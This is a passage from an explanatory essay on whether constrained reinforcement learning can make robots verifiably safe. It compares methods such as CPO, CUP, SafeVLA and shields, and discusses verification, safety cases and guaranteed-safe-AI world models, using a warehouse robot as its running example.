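Mestres and colleagues point out that filtering actions does not by itself optimize a policy under safety constraints. If the robot trained without the filter, it may keep trying to enter a busy aisle while the filter keeps stopping it at the entrance, so it would be safe but deliver nothing.

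The table compares the methods. None of them covers harms that the designer's definition of cost or safety leaves out.

| Method | Promise | Main assumptions | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSGF-RL with a chance constraint | The probability of an unsafe episode stays near or below δ | Safe starting policy, accurate estimates, many full episodes per update | The experiments constrained a discounted cost instead |
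| Sauté RL | Every episode stays within its budget | Infinite penalty, optimal policy | With a finite penalty, some overspending can still pay |
| Anytime constraint | The running total never exceeds the budget | Every possible cost is known | Learning may break the budget, and rare costs can rule out the task |
| RESPO | No violations from states in the feasible set | Accurate network for predicting violations | The network can misjudge rare or distant dangers |
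| CCPO | Conflicting updates raise reward and lower average risk | Exact gradients, small steps | No limit on the violation rate |
| Shield or control barrier function | The robot never leaves a safe set | Correct model or bounded error, safe starting state | Events outside the model, and a robot that may stop working |

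## Can constrained reinforcement learning show that an agent is verifiably safe?

In the abstract of the CPO paper, Achiam and colleagues promise "guarantees about policy behavior all throughout training". Proposition 2 bounds the cost after each exact update, but they acknowledge that their algorithm only approximates that update. A reader who saw only the abstract could easily think the guarantee covers the code.

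In the abstract of the CUP paper, Yang and colleagues claim a "rigorous safety guarantee", but in the main text they describe the same theorem as showing that the constraints are approximately satisfied. They criticize CPO and PCPO for relying on linear and quadratic approximations without a theory of the resulting error, and CUP avoids those approximations. Its bound also accounts for λ, a setting that controls how the algorithm estimates advantages.

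This extension makes the bound much looser. The version that corresponds to CPO's bound contains the factor γλ(|S| − 1) + 1, where |S| is the number of states. The factor is 1 if λ is zero, but it is about 940,000 with a million states, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. A robot that moves through continuous space has infinitely many states, so even if the proof is rigorous, this version puts no limit on the robot's cost unless λ is zero.

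### SafeVLA's claim of strong safety assurance

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) claim "strong safety assurance" for vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They trained the models on simulated household tasks using a Lagrangian method, which has no bound for a single update, so the claim rests on experiments.

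SafeVLA's cost function adds 1 each time the robot breaks one of five kinds of safety rule. For example, the robot should not collide repeatedly in tight corners, hit obstacles it saw earlier, or touch dangerous equipment. The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, which trains similar models for task success alone.

| Task | Mean cost, FLaRe | Mean cost, SafeVLA | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA |
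|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 | 1.9 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Pick up an object | 7.1 | 0.4 | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Find and pick up | 43.4 | 8.1 | 60.5% | 63.7% |

The total cost across the three tasks fell by 84% without any loss of success. In scenes where the task was impossible, SafeVLA's mean cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. This is strong evidence that constrained training made the models safer.

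Constrained reinforcement learning does not show that an agent is safe. Zhang and colleagues set the cost limit at 20% of FLaRe's cost, or about 2.3 violations per episode when the robot has to find an object. If FLaRe had committed twice as many violations, the limit would have been twice as high. A relative limit is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a safety requirement should depend on how much harm people can accept. The models also exceeded this limit in all four tests that changed the colours, lighting or materials in the scenes, with mean costs between 2.5 and 3.2.

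Zhang and colleagues also report that SafeVLA eliminated episodes with a cost above 10. This presumably describes one of the easier tasks, since the mean cost on the hardest was 8. Their reported correlations imply a sample of about 190 episodes. If none of those 190 episodes had a cost above 10, the rule of three shows only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate of such episodes is below about 1.6%.

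Zhang and colleagues also claim that SafeVLA's safety is largely independent of whether the task succeeds. They found a weak correlation between cost and success (−0.18, p = 0.014), but treated it as no correlation because they used a significance threshold of 1%. It would be significant at the more common threshold of 5%.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) reports 57% lower cost than SafeVLA on average across five benchmarks, so many of SafeVLA's remaining violations were probably avoidable. ShieldVLA uses a neural network to estimate which states are safe, and trains the model to recover when it gets close to unsafe ones. Because that estimate comes from a neural network, the evidence for ShieldVLA is experimental too. *VLSA* (2025) argues that safety training of this kind has no explicit mechanism to enforce limits while the robot runs. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, likewise describes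 SafeVLA's constraint as part of the training objective rather than a filter on the deployed robot.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets a stated requirement, from validation, which checks whether the requirement is the right one. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) deliberately covers only verification. For the warehouse robot, checking that it averages at most 25 steps per episode in danger zones is verification. Asking whether 25 steps is safe enough, and whether the requirement should mention the fire exit, is validation. The robot can pass verification while blocking the exit because the requirement doesn't mention it.

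Zhang and colleagues did try to validate their five rules by asking GPT-4 to look for unsafe behaviour that the rules did not name. They chose five new categories from its findings, including collisions with walls and improper contact with electrical appliances. Between 95% and 100% of the events in each new category also broke one of the original rules. This is encouraging, but GPT-4 could find only harms that appeared in the simulator's records. A blocked fire exit, for example, would probably not appear there unless the simulation included people who needed to get out.

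Formal verification checks mathematically whether a system meets a requirement. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. CPO has a policy network and a cost budget, but it has only samples from the environment, not a model, so its theorem does not formally verify the robot.

The missing environment model is hard to supply. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. Such software runs on a fixed and known machine, whereas a robot's designer knows the robot's surroundings only partially at best.

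Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, avoid part of this problem by verifying a robot's decisions instead of their effects. They write the decision-making program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A tool called a model checker then runs the program with every possible combination of sensor reports. In one example, a robot searches for earthquake survivors. The model checker confirms that the robot believes it can leave an area only when it also believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The robot may still miss a person under the rubble, because the proof does not show that the robot's beliefs are accurate.

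When this kind of checking was applied to a simulated satellite, a failed proof helped reveal a bug that could make the satellite try to move to two places at once. But the method needs beliefs and goals that the model checker can read, and a network trained by CPO does not contain them in that form. Fisher and colleagues say the reasons for a neural network's actions are often opaque. An engineer could use their method to check a separate program that decides which aisle to enter, and leave the steering to the network.

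### A safety case for the warehouse robot

A safety case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim about safety. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses the broader term "assurance case" and requires a justified claim that failures will not exceed a stated bound. Evidence that a system has become more reliable is not enough. For the warehouse robot, the claim could be that it has at most a 1% chance of injuring someone in the next year.

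The argument uses four numbers:

- N is the number of episodes in a year, 52,560.
- B is the mean number of steps per episode in danger zones.
- q is the highest probability of an injury during any one of those steps, whatever has happened before it.
- u is the probability that the robot injures someone *outside* the danger zones during the year.

The probability of at least one injury can't exceed the expected number of injuries, so:

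**P(injury within the year) ≤ N × B × q + u**

This holds even if episodes depend on each other. Suppose B is 25, tests of the robot's bumper and speed limiter support a q of one in a billion, and u is 0.5%. The total is then about 0.13% + 0.5% = 0.63%, which is within the claimed 1%.

The case relies on six premises. An expected-cost theorem could supply only the one in bold.

| Premise | Possible evidence |
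|---|---|
| **The trained policy averages at most 25 steps per episode in danger zones** | An expected-cost theorem or a measurement |
| Injuries outside the danger zones are rare enough (u) | A search for hazards, accident records, comments from warehouse staff |
| The simulator matches the warehouse | Comparisons with real runs, tests of brakes and sensors |
| The tail is bounded, so long stays do not raise the risk per step above q | Tests with long stays, a separate counter that stops the robot and calls a supervisor |
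| Operators notice changed conditions and stop the robot | Tested alarms, staff drills |
| A retrained network stays out of service until someone renews the evidence | Controls on software versions, repeated tests |

Even the premise in bold is difficult to derive from CPO's theorem. With a discounted budget of 5, γ = 0.995 and an ε_C of 0.01, the theorem's slack raises the allowed discounted cost to about 61. A robot could stay within this limit while spending about the last 770 steps of every episode in danger zones. With B = 770, the first term is about 4%, and the case fails. Even without the slack, the budget would allow 311 late steps in danger zones, which makes the first term 1.6%.

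Measurement works much better. Suppose an engineer freezes the policy and runs 10,000 simulated episodes. Even if their costs vary as much as the erratic policy's, with a standard deviation of 156, the standard error of the mean is only about 1.6. A measured mean of 20 would then be good evidence for a true mean below 25. So the premise that the theorem addresses is probably the easiest one to establish without the theorem.

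In this example, most of the estimated risk does not depend on the constrained cost. If the robot never entered a danger zone, the total would fall only from 0.63% to 0.5%. The remaining number, u, is also the hardest to justify, because it has to cover hazards that nobody has listed. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that accidents often follow when engineers define the system too narrowly. Even if every component meets its own requirement, the interaction between components can still cause harm. They recommend hazard analysis methods that include the people and procedures around the machine, which would be more likely to find the blocked fire exit.

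The simulator premise matters because training scenes can affect safety as much as the constraint does. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their training with the same constraint method in simplified one-room scenes, without the hazards they had designed, the mean cost for finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9. They also ran a trained policy on a physical robot and describe its obstacle avoidance as consistent with the simulation. For the warehouse case, an engineer would need to know the number of violations in such runs.

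Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor may detect weaker brakes but can't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, stop or drive only in less hazardous conditions. Engineers have to choose the response in advance and verify that too. Defining the conditions in which the robot may operate, such as a dry floor and a maximum number of people in the aisles, helps operators know when the evidence no longer applies.

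Retraining can also invalidate the evidence. Leahy and colleagues suggest that a learning system could track which parts of its verification still hold and warn its users about the rest. More ambitiously, it could run new tests and verify itself again, but somebody would have to verify the component that runs and checks those tests. Freezing the network between approved versions is simpler.

Industrial standards also call for more than evidence about an average. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends formal methods at all but its lowest level of safety integrity, although most standards barely cover autonomy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for the most capable AI models, cites a template for arguing that a model is *unable* to cause serious harm through hacking.

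### Constrained training as one layer of protection

Constrained training can still make a safety case stronger. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand a learned component well enough to certify it. They would surround it with simpler guards that check its behaviour and that engineers can analyse by conventional methods. In the strictest version of this approach, the safety case does not rely on the learned policy, regardless of how it was trained.

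A safer policy nevertheless leaves fewer dangerous situations for the guard to handle. Suppose a robot trained without constraints would approach people dangerously 100 times a year, and the guard fails one time in 1,000. We would expect 0.1 accidents a year. If constrained training reduces the dangerous approaches to 10, we would expect 0.01.

This calculation assumes that the guard is just as reliable in the ten remaining cases. If the policy and the guard use the same camera, which can't detect someone in dark clothing, they may fail together. Many guards need machine learning to recognize people or vehicles, so engineers can't always avoid this dependence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different kinds of sensors and several layers of protection.

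Experiments support this modest use of constrained training. SafeVLA had far fewer violations than FLaRe, and that improvement is worth keeping even though no theorem explains its size. But an engineer would have to measure how often the guard and the policy fail together before claiming the full tenfold reduction in accidents.

### Guarantees from an explicit world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set a higher standard. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in safety-critical AI, partly because testers may miss the inputs that an adversary later finds. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, has a quantitative guarantee produced by three components:

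- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings,
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and
- a verifier, which checks the system against the specification under that model and produces a proof or a bound.

CPO clearly does not meet Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, although they do not reserve the word "verified" for systems that meet it. CPO has no explicit world model, and its assumptions about the warehouse are implicit in the training data. Dalrymple and colleagues call this Level 0 on their scale of world models. Higher levels include a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, causal models that experts have fully audited, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics.

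The shield that divided the warehouse floor into cells is a small example of Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, because it combines a model of how people move, a rule against collisions and a proof. For human behaviour, they also recommend a proof that covers every move in a stated set, so that nobody has to predict which one a person will make.

The definition doesn't restrict how developers train the agent, so a policy trained by CPO could be part of a guaranteed safe system, provided a separate verifier checked the policy or each of its actions.

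The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a policy that provably meets its specification under a model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then:

**P(the policy meets its specification in reality) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ**

If ε is one in a million, the formula gives 99.9% for an episode of 1,000 steps. Over the robot's 53 million steps in a year, it gives practically zero. To reach 99% for the year, ε would have to be about one in five billion. The formula is pessimistic because it counts every error in the model as a violation, even though many would be harmless. But it shows how accurate a model must be for a proof to cover years of operation.

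### Is such a world model possible?

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model of an open environment. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that formal verification deduces results from fully specified rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with such rules, software would struggle to get accurate enough data about the world. Dickson is therefore extremely sceptical that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar argument by Jilk, who considers it intractable to link an agent's actions to real-world outcomes without a complete physical model. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative".

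In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because its designers still have to show that it matches reality. He would prefer that they work directly on listing the threats that concern them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later reply by one of the position paper's authors, names this talk and Dickson's post as the two most substantive critiques.

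Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the complaint that the world is too complex, and give three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model would produce a weaker guarantee.
- If an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it should also be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models.
- Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

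The reply about uncertainty helps only with uncertainties that the designers recognize. If a model omits forklifts, the guarantee derived from it will not be weakened to account for them. The argument from capable AI is about future systems, and it is not fully convincing even for them, because a planner can succeed most of the time with a model that is wrong about rare events, while a safety guarantee may depend on those events.

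The point about explicit assumptions is stronger, particularly against anyone who calls a constrained policy verified based on simulated training. The simulator's assumptions may be just as wrong, and they are harder to find. The point is weaker against Hatfield-Dodds, who also wants designers to state what could go wrong but doubts that the formal proof adds enough to be worth the effort.

How much a world model must cover depends on the environment and the property to be proved. Leahy and colleagues classify a robot in a strictly controlled assembly plant as automated rather than autonomous, because its designers can predict all of its behaviour. A warehouse operator can create similar conditions by fencing off an aisle and locking the gate while the robot is inside. To prove that the robot never hits a person there, an engineer needs a model of little more than the fence, the lock and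 the robot's braking distance. A household robot has no such boundary. Zhang and colleagues used a collection of 150,000 simulated indoor scenes, but a real home could still contain a hazard that appears in none of them.
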